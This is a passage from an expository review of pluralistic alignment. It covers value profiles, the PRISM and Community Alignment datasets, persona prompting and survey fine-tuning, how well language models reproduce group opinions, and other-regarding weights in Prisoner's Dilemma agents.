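Ratings of a model's replies are closer to what an assistant does. But people can only rate the replies they are shown, so if a mourner wanted a prayer and saw four secular replies, the ratings would not record that wish. Ratings also reflect taste in writing as well as values. In one large dataset, people gave somewhat higher scores to replies that were longer, contained numbered lists or ended with a question.

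Value profiles record what matters to someone across many situations. Many researchers use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. *Basic Human Values* lists ten values that he believes people in all cultures recognise, including security, tradition, achievement and benevolence, and arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as tradition and conformity, have similar motives, while values on opposite sides, such as tradition and stimulation, tend to conflict. People rank the values differently, but samples from 67 nations support the same circular structure. Local researchers in 18 countries added items they thought the list had missed, and these fit the existing ten values.

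These values are abstract, so they don't specify what each one requires in practice. Two devout patients could have identical scores for tradition but belong to religions that teach opposite things about stopping dialysis.

Free-text accounts can supply such details. People can describe their own values, or a language model can write a description from their past ratings. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues used a model, and on their four large datasets the descriptions kept more than 70 per cent of the useful information in the ratings. A person could also read her description and correct it. But a description that predicts her ratings well may still give the wrong reasons for them, and people's own accounts are often general. When 1,500 people described their values for one dataset, common themes included honesty, hard work and empathy, which the son and the daughter could both sincerely claim.

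### Two datasets of human judgements

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 participants in late 2023 through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, and paid them £9 an hour. Participants first completed a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted AI to behave. Most then held six conversations with language models: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about something that people in their community disagree on. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, answered each opening message. The participant rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued with the model that scored highest. This produced 8,011 conversations, each linked to its participant's profile.

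The participants were born in 75 countries. The British and American samples roughly match the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and the researchers set quotas for the rest of the world so that no region would dominate. Even so, the participants are disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all of them speak English. The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes a reply good. In other projects, managers or clients often decide which values the people who label data should prioritise, as Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*.

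Kirk and colleagues then used the ratings to simulate what happens when a small group picks one model for everyone. Compared with the picks of representative groups, the models picked by groups of 100 white Americans tended to get higher ratings from the American sample as a whole but lower ratings from non-white Americans. This is a milder version of the cancellation example, drawn from real data. No model suited most people. American participants preferred even the most popular model only 45 per cent of the time when they saw it beside three random others. Participants also disagreed about whether an AI system should reflect their values. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the importance of this at 54 on average, with answers spread widely on both sides, while factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness all averaged above 85.

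PRISM has the problem of missing options because its replies came from models with similar habits. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) measured this problem in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* by sampling sets of four replies from each of 21 models to everyday requests. On average, only 15 per cent of the sets contained a reply that leaned towards traditional or religious values, and only 30 per cent contained one that put economic and physical security ahead of self-expression. Making the models' word choices more random did not reliably help, but asking a model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values" raised the figures to 60 and 53 per cent.

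This technique produced the Community Alignment dataset. A data-labelling company supplied 3,603 participants in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who earned between $28 and $90 an hour depending on their country and education. For each opening message, participants chose among three deliberately varied replies and one ordinary one. They then continued the conversation for up to three more turns, choosing among four replies each time. Participants wrote some of the opening messages themselves, and the others were fixed so that many people judged the same replies. The dataset contains 233,319 comparisons. Two-thirds are in languages other than English, and 44 per cent include the participant's explanation of their choice. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 of the prompts, which shows directly how much participants disagree.

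Zhang and colleagues also trained some models on varied replies and others on ordinary ones. With ordinary replies, fine-tuning barely shifted a model towards any chosen set of values. With varied replies, the judge preferred the fine-tuned model to the original about 70 to 90 per cent of the time. Another language model was both the rater and the judge, so the experiment shows that varied replies make preferences easier to learn, but not how well a model would then serve people. The study also covered only five countries, and a language model decided what counted as diverse.

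### Prompting a model with a group or a persona

The simplest method is to describe a group in the prompt. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to do this. For Americans who live in the South, for example, the prompt can include a survey question about region with "South" as the answer, a first-person statement such as "I currently reside in the South", or an instruction to answer as if one lived there. The researchers then read off the probability that the model assigns to each answer option, without running it many times. The wording can matter a great deal. With Llama-3-70B, the "as if" instruction gave results further from the real survey than assuming that every option was equally popular.

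A persona combines several such details, for example a 60-year-old Catholic nurse from Ohio. Developers can easily write thousands of personas, but because these are invented people rather than survey respondents, writing more of them does not show how common their views are.

The prompt can also contain a person's values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, used a 57-item questionnaire that measures 19 values from a later version of Schwartz's theory. Each score shows how much a value matters to someone compared with that person's own average. For every request, a language model rates the relevance of each value as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies this rating by the person's score for that value, then puts the two values with the highest results into the prompt.

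Suppose the son scores +1.4 for tradition, −0.6 for self-direction and +0.8 for caring, and the relevance of these values to the question about dialysis is 1, 1 and 0.5. Multiplying each score by its relevance gives 1.4, −0.6 and 0.4, so the model receives tradition and caring. The prompt also includes the information that self-direction matters little to him. If the daughter scores −1.2, +1.0 and +0.8, her products are −1.2, 1.0 and 0.4, and the model receives self-direction and caring.

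Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared prompts containing different information about a person, using 152 varied profiles from a representative American sample and dilemmas written by a language model. Prompts with the person's selected values produced replies that fitted their priorities better than prompts with their demographic details or even their full profile did. The replies were meant to express the person's priorities, so a good fit does not mean that the person would agree with the advice.

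Any prompt that names a group may change a model's answers without making them more accurate. For example, adding the word "Catholic" may move an answer further from what Catholics think. Wu and Bodhwani propose measuring the distance between the model's answers and the group's real answers, first without the label and then with it, and subtracting the second distance from the first. The label helped only if the result is positive. They also recommend including questions on which groups barely differ, because a model that produces a difference there is probably relying on a stereotype.

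### Fine-tuning on survey results

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Suh and colleagues built a dataset called SubPOP from two long-running American surveys, with 3,362 questions and about 70,000 pairs of a group and its answers. Each training step has four parts:

1. The model receives a description of a group and a survey question.
2. It assigns a probability to each answer option.
3. A formula compares these probabilities with the shares of the group that chose each option.
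4. The training program adjusts the model to reduce the difference.

The formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up P_human × ln(P_human / P_model) over the options. It is zero when the two distributions match, and it penalises a model heavily for almost ruling out an answer that people give. In the car-free streets question, the real shares are 50, 30 and 20 per cent. A model that predicts 80, 15 and 5 per cent gets a penalty of 0.25. A model that predicts 50, 49.9 and 0.1 per cent is closer by total variation distance, but its penalty is 0.91 because it predicts that almost nobody wants to keep current access. Training on only the most popular answer would push the predicted shares of both smaller groups towards zero.

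On topics absent from the training data, the fine-tuned models' predictions were 32 to 46 per cent closer to the survey results than those of the best alternative. The models could have improved just by learning how Americans in general answer surveys, so the researchers checked whether the predictions depended on the named group, and found that they did. When they named one level of education and compared the prediction with the real answers of people at another, the error grew with the gap between the two levels, as the difference between the real groups' answers does. The same pattern held even for levels of education that were not in the training data.

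A model trained on multiple-choice questions learns how often a group picks each option, but it may still not know how the group's members would want a grieving relative to be advised. Developers can also fine-tune a model on text that researchers have labelled with Schwartz's values, but *Model vs. User* (2026) objects that this fixes the value profile at training time, while users and situations vary.

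### Combining models of different communities

Another approach, *Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024), gives each community its own small model. Six of these were trained on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media. A larger general model then uses their comments on a question differently for each target. For an Overton answer, it summarises all six comments. For a steerable answer, it picks the comment that best reflects the requested perspective and bases its reply on it. For a distributional answer, it estimates the probability of each option once per comment and takes a weighted average of the estimates.

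The weights can be population shares. Suppose a city has two communities. One has 60 per cent of the people, and its model gives a probability of 0.7 to broad expansion of car-free streets. The other has 40 per cent, and its model gives a probability of 0.2. The combined probability is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5.

Developers can add a neglected community without retraining the larger model, which is useful when a company keeps that model's inner workings secret. But a community that has no model of its own goes unrepresented, however the others are weighted. If every community has equal weight, splitting one in two increases its influence even though nobody's views have changed. If there were two communities, for example, the divided one's share of the total weight would rise from a half to two-thirds. The evidence on how well the method predicts the distribution of a group's answers is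 mixed. Suh and colleagues found that it identified a group's most popular answer more often than simple prompting did, but that its predicted shares for each answer were further from the survey results than equal shares would have been. This may be partly because the communities were six political news and social media sources, which are a poor stand-in for age groups or religions.

In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) train a single small model to present several perspectives in Overton answers, without using separate models.

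### Inferring hidden groups from choices

Sometimes developers have many people's choices but no useful labels. The usual model of such choices scores every reply and applies the exp(β × utility) rule from inverse planning, with the score as the utility and β = 1. If the model uses one set of scores for everyone, faith-affirming and secular replies must get equal scores, so it represents the divided mourners as people with no preference between the two.

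*MiCRo* (2025) assumes instead that every judgement comes from one of K hidden groups, each with its own scores. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes a common way to find such groups. A program starts with a guess at each group's scores. It assigns each person to the group whose scores best predict that person's choices, recalculates each group's scores from its new members, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

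This needs several choices from each person, because one choice each can't distinguish the divided mourners from people who don't mind either way. Among the divided mourners, someone who picks a faith-affirming reply once will pick one again with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Among people who don't mind, the probability is 0.5. Community Alignment is well suited to this work because half of its participants held at least 26 conversations, compared with a typical six in PRISM. *EpiPersona* (2026) infers a hidden persona for each person from such choices.

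The designer usually sets the number of groups, K. If K is two, the program will return two groups, even when the population has five factions or none. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues grouped people by written value profiles and found that the right number depends on the subject. For American political opinions and for judgements of whether a conversation was toxic, two groups captured more than half of the useful information about individuals, and eight did about as well as a separate profile for each person. Groups were much less informative for hate speech and moral judgements, where people may differ in too many ways to fit into a few groups.

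A hidden group that predicts choices may also not be a community in the usual sense. It could be everyone who likes short replies. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking that the same groups appear with new samples and questions, and asking people whether a label such as "traditionalists" fits them.

### What researchers have and have not tried

Wu and Bodhwani found 70 works on pluralistic alignment or closely related subjects. Only 29 met their stricter criteria, which required one of the three targets and a real human population as the reference. Some of these 29 tested several combinations, so the table adds up to 38.

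| Target | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

Each work was coded once, with no independent check, and a zero means only that the search found no work that met the criteria. The zero for steering towards a whole population partly reflects how the survey defines its categories. The two zeros in the Overton row are more informative. They mean that the survey found no work testing whether a model can cover the range of views that members of a particular country or subgroup consider defensible.

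That range matters to the dialysis family. By matching a distribution, the assistant could learn that most members of the son's religion oppose stopping treatment, and steering could produce an argument for their position. Neither method would show whether those members think a faithful person could reasonably decide to stop, which might be what the son most needs to know. Wu and Bodhwani suggest asking well-sampled groups the same contested question and recording which positions each group finds defensible, including those most of its members reject.

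## How accurately language models reproduce the values of groups

Researchers can check how accurately a model represents a group by comparing its predictions with members' poll answers. The best models now predict national opinion about as accurately as a random poll of 20 to 50 people would. They do worse for populations with little presence online, and tests have given conflicting results on whether they can predict an individual's answers.

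### The first tests

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared language models' answers with those of Americans. Its dataset, OpinionQA, was built from 1,498 questions that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, had put to its national panel. Models trained on human ratings leaned to the left. One of them, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, tended to give only the dominant view of certain groups, for example expressing more than 99 per cent approval for Joe Biden. GlobalOpinionQA, a 2023 dataset by Durmus and colleagues, extended the comparison to surveys from many countries. According to *synthetic respondents*, a researcher's notes on the field, the default answers of the model tested were closest to American and European opinion, and naming another country in the prompt shifted them partly towards stereotypes.

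A model whose default answers favour one group's views may still predict other groups' views well. For example, an assistant that gives left-leaning answers when asked for its opinion might still estimate conservative opinion accurately when asked to. Most recent tests measure this ability to predict others' views.

### Worth a poll of two dozen people

In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen models on 961 questions from seven survey programmes, including both 2023 datasets. Most models received a description of the population, a question and its answer options, and had to estimate the percentage of people choosing each option.

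The researchers then calculated how many randomly chosen people a pollster would have to interview to match the model's accuracy. If θₖ is the true share of people who choose option k, the expected squared error of a random sample of n people is V/n, where V is the sum of θₖ(1 − θₖ) over the options. A model with a mean squared error of G is therefore as accurate as a random sample of r = V/G people.

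Suppose 60 per cent of a country supports a policy and 40 per cent opposes it, so V = 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. A model that predicts 70 and 30 per cent is off by 0.1 on each option, so its squared error is G = 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Dividing V by G gives 24, which means the model is about as accurate as a survey of 24 respondents. Bang and colleagues averaged V and G over many questions before dividing.

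| Source of the prediction | Worth in respondents |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for every option | 4 |
| Five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters | 6 to 8 |
| Average real answer to other questions with the same options | 8 |
| Another population's real answer to the same question | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 21 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 23 |

A developer with only a small open model would do better to borrow another country's survey result.

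Some of these scores may reflect memorisation, because the survey results were public before the models were trained. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents, compared with 13 to 79 on the other six programmes. Bang and colleagues therefore added 250 questions from polls that nine pollsters conducted in October and early November 2026, after all the models had been trained. On these questions, the models were worth 7 to 49 respondents. The scores rose because most of the new polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where every model does better. On Afrobarometer, Latinobarómetro and GlobalOpinionQA, the best model was worth only 13 to 17 respondents.

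An average also hides how much accuracy varies between questions. A tenth of the questions produced half of the best model's squared error. Checking against a second model would not reliably identify these questions, because when the best model missed by more than five percentage points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93 per cent of the time. All sixteen models combined were as accurate as a sample of 25 respondents, barely better than the best model alone.

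Models can appear more accurate when they are tested on a single familiar topic. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) tested four models on how widespread people in different countries think support for climate action is. Because the survey results were already public, the researchers altered and removed parts of the prompt to check whether the models were repeating them from memory. But national averages of what people think others believe reveal little about how groups within a country differ.

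### Differences between groups

To test smaller groups, Bang and colleagues used 246 questions from a weekly American poll that reports results for twenty groups by demographics, party, ideology and past vote. Using the national result as the estimate for every group was as accurate as surveying 15 people from the group. The eleven GPT and Claude models were as accurate as surveying between 6 and 27 people, so the weakest did worse than the national result. For broad groups such as men and women, the national result was as accurate as surveying 179 people, and the best model was only as accurate as surveying 34.

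The models improved greatly when the prompt included the real national result for the question. Claude Fable 5.2 rose from 27 to 163 respondents, and the weakest model from 6 to 36. This works because a model tends to make the same mistake about a group as about the whole country. Suppose it predicts that 50 per cent of the country and 62 per cent of young people support a policy, but the real national figure is 40 per cent. Adding the predicted 12-point gap to the real figure gives 52 per cent for young people, which is usually a better estimate than 62. This correction alone raised Claude Fable 5.2 from 27 to 116 respondents. An assistant with access to current national surveys could represent groups much better than one that relies on its training.

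European data also suggest that recent models usually get the direction of a group difference right. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) examined 382 group differences too large to be sampling noise. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 predicted no difference in 14 to 20 per cent of these cases, giving the national figure instead. When they did predict a difference, they got its direction right 87 to 88 per cent of the time.

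The size of the differences between groups is harder to reproduce. Many researchers build simulated respondents, often called digital twins, from the profiles of real people and then add up their answers. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that surveys of digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith adds that the twins exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

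Morris, Leff and Enns also found digital twins unreliable in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* In four experiments, the twins got a few prominent questions right and missed most of the others. One system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. The report comes from Verasight, a survey company with an interest in the continued use of human respondents. Bang and colleagues also found that simulating a panel of sixteen people did not consistently work better than asking a model for the percentages directly.

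### Outsiders' views and missing variety

A model can correctly predict what percentage of a group will give each answer and still sound nothing like a member of the group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) therefore studied free-text answers in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*. They describe misportrayal, where a model describes a group as outsiders see it, and flattening, where it erases the differences within the group.

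The researchers surveyed 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities defined by race, gender, race and gender combined, age, and disability. Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of a different group would. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two open models with 7 billion parameters then answered each question 100 times in the role of a group member. The questions asked what life is like for a member of the group, what the person thinks about political topics such as immigration, and whether a message is offensive. The researchers used six measures to test whether each model's answers were closer to those of real members or to the outsiders' imitations.

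When asked what life is like, models were significantly closer to the outsiders in 18 of 24 comparisons when speaking as a person with impaired vision, 16 as a non-binary person and 23 as a White person. On political questions, the counts out of 48 were 27 for impaired vision, 32 for non-binary people and only 15 for White people. GPT-4, answering about immigration as someone with impaired vision, mentioned not being able to see "the faces of individuals seeking entry". A sighted person might well imagine that blindness dominates a blind person's politics. There was no such pattern in answers about whether a message was offensive.

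Wang and colleagues attribute misportrayal to the training text, which rarely records who wrote it. The phrase "a blind person", for example, often appears in text that a sighted person wrote about blind people. Names are more likely than group labels to accompany what people write themselves, so the researchers replaced "Black man" in prompts with names such as Darnell Pierre. This usually brought the answers closer to those of Black participants but did not make them match, which supports the explanation.

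All four models also gave less varied answers than people did on almost every measure. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only three of five possible positions. Models answering as a non-binary person often described how hard it is when others ignore one's pronouns. One real participant used both "he" and "they", a complication that did not appear in the models' answers. Making GPT-4's word choices more random did not solve the problem, because its answers became gibberish before they became as varied in meaning as people's.

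These models date from 2023. Wang and colleagues expect newer ones to fail in the same ways if developers train them on similar text with similar methods. Smith's finding about nearly universal answers suggests that flattening has persisted in at least some simulations. The recent survey tests cannot show whether misportrayal has also persisted, because percentages do not show whose voice a model is imitating.

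### Imitating particular people

In the dialysis case, the assistant is advising one son, who may not think like most members of his religion. A digital twin of him would be a model that uses his interview or past survey answers to predict how he would answer new questions.

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes two encouraging early results. One team built digital twins of more than 1,000 people from interviews and reported a relative accuracy of 85 per cent on the General Social Survey. Another team made Twin-2K-500, a dataset of more than 2,000 people who each answered over 500 questions. Twins built from it matched the real person's answers 72 per cent of the time, which the team also reported as a relative accuracy of 88 per cent.

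Relative accuracy divides the twin's score by how often people repeat their own answers when asked again. The two figures for Twin-2K-500 imply that people did so about 82 per cent of the time (0.72 / 0.88). The adjustment is reasonable, because nobody should expect a twin to be more consistent than the person, but it raises every score, including those of methods that use no personal information. If nine in ten members of the son's religion oppose stopping treatment, a program that answers "oppose" for all of them will be right 90 per cent of the time but wrong about everyone who disagrees. The Twin-2K-500 twins performed less well on other measures. They reproduced only about half of the experimental effects tested, such as a change in people's answers when the researchers changed the question.

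*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared four language models with a lookup that predicts a person's answer from demographics. On the General Social Survey, the lookup was right 58.9 per cent of the time. The best model tied with it, and the weakest scored 49.6 per cent. On the World Values Survey, which covers many countries, the models scored 13.9 to 21.8 percentage points below the lookup when asked for a single answer. Relative accuracy divides a method's accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. If that rate were the same for the General Social Survey as for Twin-2K-500, the lookup's relative accuracy would be about 72 per cent, which seems high for a method that uses only demographics.

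*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) leaves out comparisons with a lookup of other people's answers, because the lookup needs answers to the question the model is trying to predict, and a researcher planning a new survey does not have them. This is a good reason to use a model when no survey exists, but it does not show that the model understands anyone as an individual. The lookup is the right comparison for testing that claim. In September 2026, the Science News article *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) still described digital twins as unable to replicate the views of the people they imitate.

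### Why preference training narrows the answers

When language models learn from text, the usual training penalty, called cross-entropy, is lowest when a model's probabilities match the real proportions. If 70 per cent of writers say yes to something and 30 per cent say no, the average penalty is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q), where q is the probability that the model gives to "yes". The penalty is 0.61 at q = 0.7 and 1.39 at q = 0.99, so exaggerating the majority raises it. This counts against the explanation given by Wang and colleagues, who blame flattening on this stage of training because they say it rewards the most likely output.

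Preference training instead rewards a model for giving the majority's answer. People compare the model's replies, and training makes the replies they would choose more likely. Suppose 70 per cent of raters favour "yes". If the model answers "yes" with probability q, a random rater will approve of its answer with probability 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q. This is highest at q = 1, so the model scores best by never giving the minority's answer. Developers usually add a penalty for differing too much from the original model, which weakens this incentive but doesn't reverse it.

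The 99 per cent approval for Biden fits this account, and Wang and colleagues also suspect that preference training contributes to the GPT models' especially uniform answers. But preference training is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because one of the open models they tested, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, also gave less varied answers than people, even though its makers had filtered moralising out of its training examples.

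### What fine-tuning on surveys recovers

Fine-tuning a model on the share of people who chose each answer trains it to match those proportions again. Suh and colleagues used this approach to bring predictions for American groups much closer to survey results. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) examined what else such training changes in a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters.

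Jo trained the model on 70 per cent of the OpinionQA questions and tested it on questions it had not seen. The mean Wasserstein distance between its answers and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13. This distance depends on how much probability would have to move, and how far along the answer scale, for the model's answers to match the public's. Confusing "a top priority" with "should not be done" therefore increases the distance more than confusing it with "an important, but not a top priority".

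Jo also tried adjusting only the temperature, a setting that makes a model's probabilities more even or more concentrated. The best single temperature reduced the distance to 0.17. Choosing the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, but this required knowing the real answers. Adjusting the temperature could therefore remove about half of the original error without changing how the model ranked the answers. This does not prove that the model represented people's opinions accurately, since making the probabilities more even can also reduce the error of a model that is guessing.

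Training on one topic nearly always improved predictions on others. Training on questions about politics, for example, helped with questions about trust in institutions. But the model trained on opinions did worse on most subjects in a general knowledge test, while its ordinary conversation showed no clear change. Jo trained a second copy on survey answers from the game show *Family Feud*. This copy did better on the knowledge test, but about a third of its short stories broke off early, its jokes lacked punchlines, and it gave a less friendly answer when Jo asked how it was.

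Jo offers guesses about these side effects but did not test them. The experiments used one very small model and the answers of the American public as a whole, so they cannot show how training on the views of many groups would change a large assistant. They do give developers a reason to test abilities that seem unrelated to opinions.

### Three sources of error

When a model misrepresents a group's values, the remedy depends on the cause. One cause is missing data. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that 37 per cent of the world's people have never used the internet, and some cultures pass on their traditions mainly by speech. Ziems and colleagues note that developers can also discard existing text because their filters for "quality" may reflect their own values.

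Data can also be out of date. *ChronoCulture* (2026) includes a survey question on whether people in France worry too much about the environment and not enough about prices and jobs. The most common answer was "agree" in 2010 and "disagree" in 2020. Supplying real answers should help if missing data is the problem, and it often does. When Bang and colleagues put the results of half a weekly poll in the prompt, the worth of Claude Fable 5.2's predictions for the other half rose from 31 to about 50 respondents. Some of that gain may come from the pollster's sample and methods, since answers from other pollsters that week barely helped.

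Training can also distort what a model has already learned. Developers can check for this by comparing the model's answers before and after preference training. If the model reproduces a minority view before this training but never afterward, collecting more text from the minority may not help, because the same training could suppress the view again.

Sometimes the question is wrong for the group. Wang and colleagues give the example of autism. Relatives and caretakers have often spoken for autistic people and pressed for medical treatment, while autistic people's own preference for accommodation and less stigma has received less attention. If a survey asked autistic people which treatment researchers should fund first, a model could match their responses perfectly, but its answers would not show that many of them reject the aim of treatment.

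Similarly, a pollster might ask members of the son's religion whether patients should have the right to refuse dialysis, when the members would rather ask what a family owes to someone who is dying. A test with fixed questions and answers cannot detect this error, however many people take part. To detect it, researchers would have to let members of the group write some of the questions, or at least answer in their own words and say when a question leaves out what matters to them.

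## Giving another's welfare weight in an agent's decisions

The simplest way to make a system act on what it knows about people is to include their outcomes when it compares its options.

### A weight on the other's outcome

For each action it could take, the agent calculates:

score = (1 − λ) × own outcome + λ × other's outcome

The other-regarding weight, λ, is a number from 0 to 1. At 0 the agent considers only its own outcome, at 0.5 it counts its own and the other party's equally, and at 1 it considers only the other party's. These outcomes usually depend on what both parties do, so a separate model predicts the other party's behaviour. That model represents cognitive empathy, and λ represents empathic concern.

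The standard test is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A selfish player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet two selfish players end up worse off than two cooperators.

Suppose the agent expects its partner to cooperate with probability p.

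| Action | Agent's expected payoff | Partner's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3p | 3p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 2p |
| Defect | 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p | 1 − p |

Cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 + p and raises the partner's by 4 − p. It therefore scores higher when λ(4 − p) > (1 − λ)(1 + p), which simplifies to λ > (1 + p)/5.

The threshold is 0.4 against a sure cooperator but only 0.2 against a sure defector, because cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 4. The defector then gets 5 and the agent gets 0. An agent with λ = 0.3 cooperates with a partner it expects to defect and defects on one it expects to cooperate, which is the opposite of what people do when they return favours and resist exploitation. This happens because the formula includes how much the partner would gain, but not how the partner has behaved.

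It also assumes that both outcomes are on the same scale. If someone recorded the partner's payoffs in units half the size, those numbers would double, and the agent with λ = 0.3 would start cooperating with partners certain to cooperate, even though its λ had not changed. A game's designer sets the scale, but there is no agreed scale for comparing a mother's pain with her son's guilt.

### Prediction without concern

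*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) tests the formula in repeated games. Active inference is a theory, originally from neuroscience, in which an agent chooses actions that it expects to bring about preferred outcomes and reduce its uncertainty. Here the preferred outcomes are the payoffs, so the agents use the formula above, sometimes with a bonus for moves that would reveal more about the partner.

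In the main experiment, two agents played 100 rounds, and the researchers repeated this 20 times for each pair of λ values. After every round, both agents saw both moves. They looked only one round ahead and chose the higher-scoring action more often, but not always.

The agents could predict a partner in two ways. The basic method assumed that the partner wanted a high payoff and expected the agent to keep cooperating as often as before. The learning method also applied Bayes' rule to the partner's moves to infer how inclined it was to cooperate, how strongly it reciprocated, how consistent it was and what its λ was.

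When both agents had the same λ, they both cooperated in the following shares of rounds:

| λ of both agents | With learning | Without learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.4 | 53.0% | 28.5% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| 0.7 | 99.1% | 99.7% |

Pairs with a high λ also recovered quickly when one of them happened to defect, while pairs with a low λ usually stayed in mutual defection.

When the two weights differed, the agent with the lower weight earned more, and its advantage grew with the difference. An agent with λ = 0.6 cooperated in nearly every round with a partner at λ = 0 and earned about 5 points less per round than its partner. Albarracin and colleagues also matched this agent with a program that always defects. The agent predicted the defections almost perfectly but kept cooperating and earned nothing, because its λ was fixed and did not fall in response to exploitation.

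In the most important comparison, better prediction did not produce cooperation until agents also gave weight (λ) to their partner's payoff. Without learning, two agents with λ = 0 defected in every round. With learning, both still defected in 96 per cent of rounds. Two agents with the same learning method and λ = 0.6 both cooperated in 95 per cent of rounds.

This result partly follows from the algebra. At λ = 0, the condition λ > (1 + p)/5 fails for every value of p, so no prediction can make cooperation the better choice within a single round. But against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies its partner's previous move, an agent with λ = 0.3 cooperated 47 per cent of the time when it looked one round ahead and 95 per cent when it looked two rounds ahead. Even a completely selfish agent looking two rounds ahead should cooperate if tit-for-tat is about to cooperate, because cooperating now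 and defecting next earns 3 + 5 = 8, while defecting twice earns 5 + 1 = 6. Albarracin and colleagues accept that patient self-interest may explain some of the cooperation they attribute to λ.

Their exact thresholds are also less reliable than the general pattern. With a partner at λ = 0.7 and no learning, mutual cooperation occurs in 73 per cent of rounds in one analysis, where the agent's own λ is 0.25, but in 12 per cent in another, where it is 0.3. The descriptions of the two setups appear to match.

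### From two players to larger systems

In this toy game, an agent predicts its partner well and never helps. That one counterexample is enough to show that understanding others does not by itself guarantee treating them well. The game also makes a design fault easy to find, since anyone who gives a machine a fixed concern for others should expect selfish partners to exploit it. Albarracin and colleagues expect the same gap between predicting and helping in any system that keeps its predictions about a partner separate from the value it gives the partner's outcomes.

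The thresholds depend on the game's payoffs, so they do not apply to other settings. The agents also know exactly what each outcome is worth to their partner, which is the hardest thing to find out about a family divided over dialysis. Because a researcher sets the weight λ by hand, the game cannot show how a system might acquire one, for instance through a "sympathy reward" that makes another's good feelings rewarding to it.

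A language model has no λ that an engineer can directly read or adjust, so researchers have to work from its behaviour. Psychologists measure something similar in people using a task called Social Value Orientation, in which a person divides resources between themselves and someone else. People who give others more weight on this task also cooperate more in the Centipede Game, where two players take turns choosing whether to pass on a growing sum or end the game by taking the larger share. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) reports that conditioning models on such orientations brought their play closer to people's.

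Fine-tuning is another way to make an agent weigh others' welfare. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o separately on two sets of choices in a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves first. One set was calculated to be best for a purely self-interested player, and the other for a morally motivated player.

Choices that require the agent to sacrifice something are the most informative about λ, the weight it gives another's welfare. When the agent sacrifices nothing by helping, any λ above 0 is enough, so a helpful reply is little evidence of how large the weight is. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) placed language-model agents in repeated dilemmas with an explicit moral context. The agents often failed to act morally, particularly when doing so was against their own interests.

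### Imagining oneself in the other's place

Before language models became the main focus, researchers tried to build concern for others into small agents that learn by trial and error. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) bases its method on the golden rule. Deep Q-learning trains a neural network to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. In the paper's version, the agent also imagines, after every move, that it has swapped places with its neighbour. It uses its own network to estimate the reward it could expect in that position, and treats the result as the neighbour's expected reward. A "selfishness" setting, equivalent to 1 − λ, determines how much weight the agent gives its own expected reward.

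In one test, a robot shared a room with a cat that wandered at random. The robot earned 1 point for every step it survived, and if the two collided, their positions determined which one was harmed. The cat was the only danger in the room and left if it was harmed, so a selfish robot benefited from hurting it. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming the cat.

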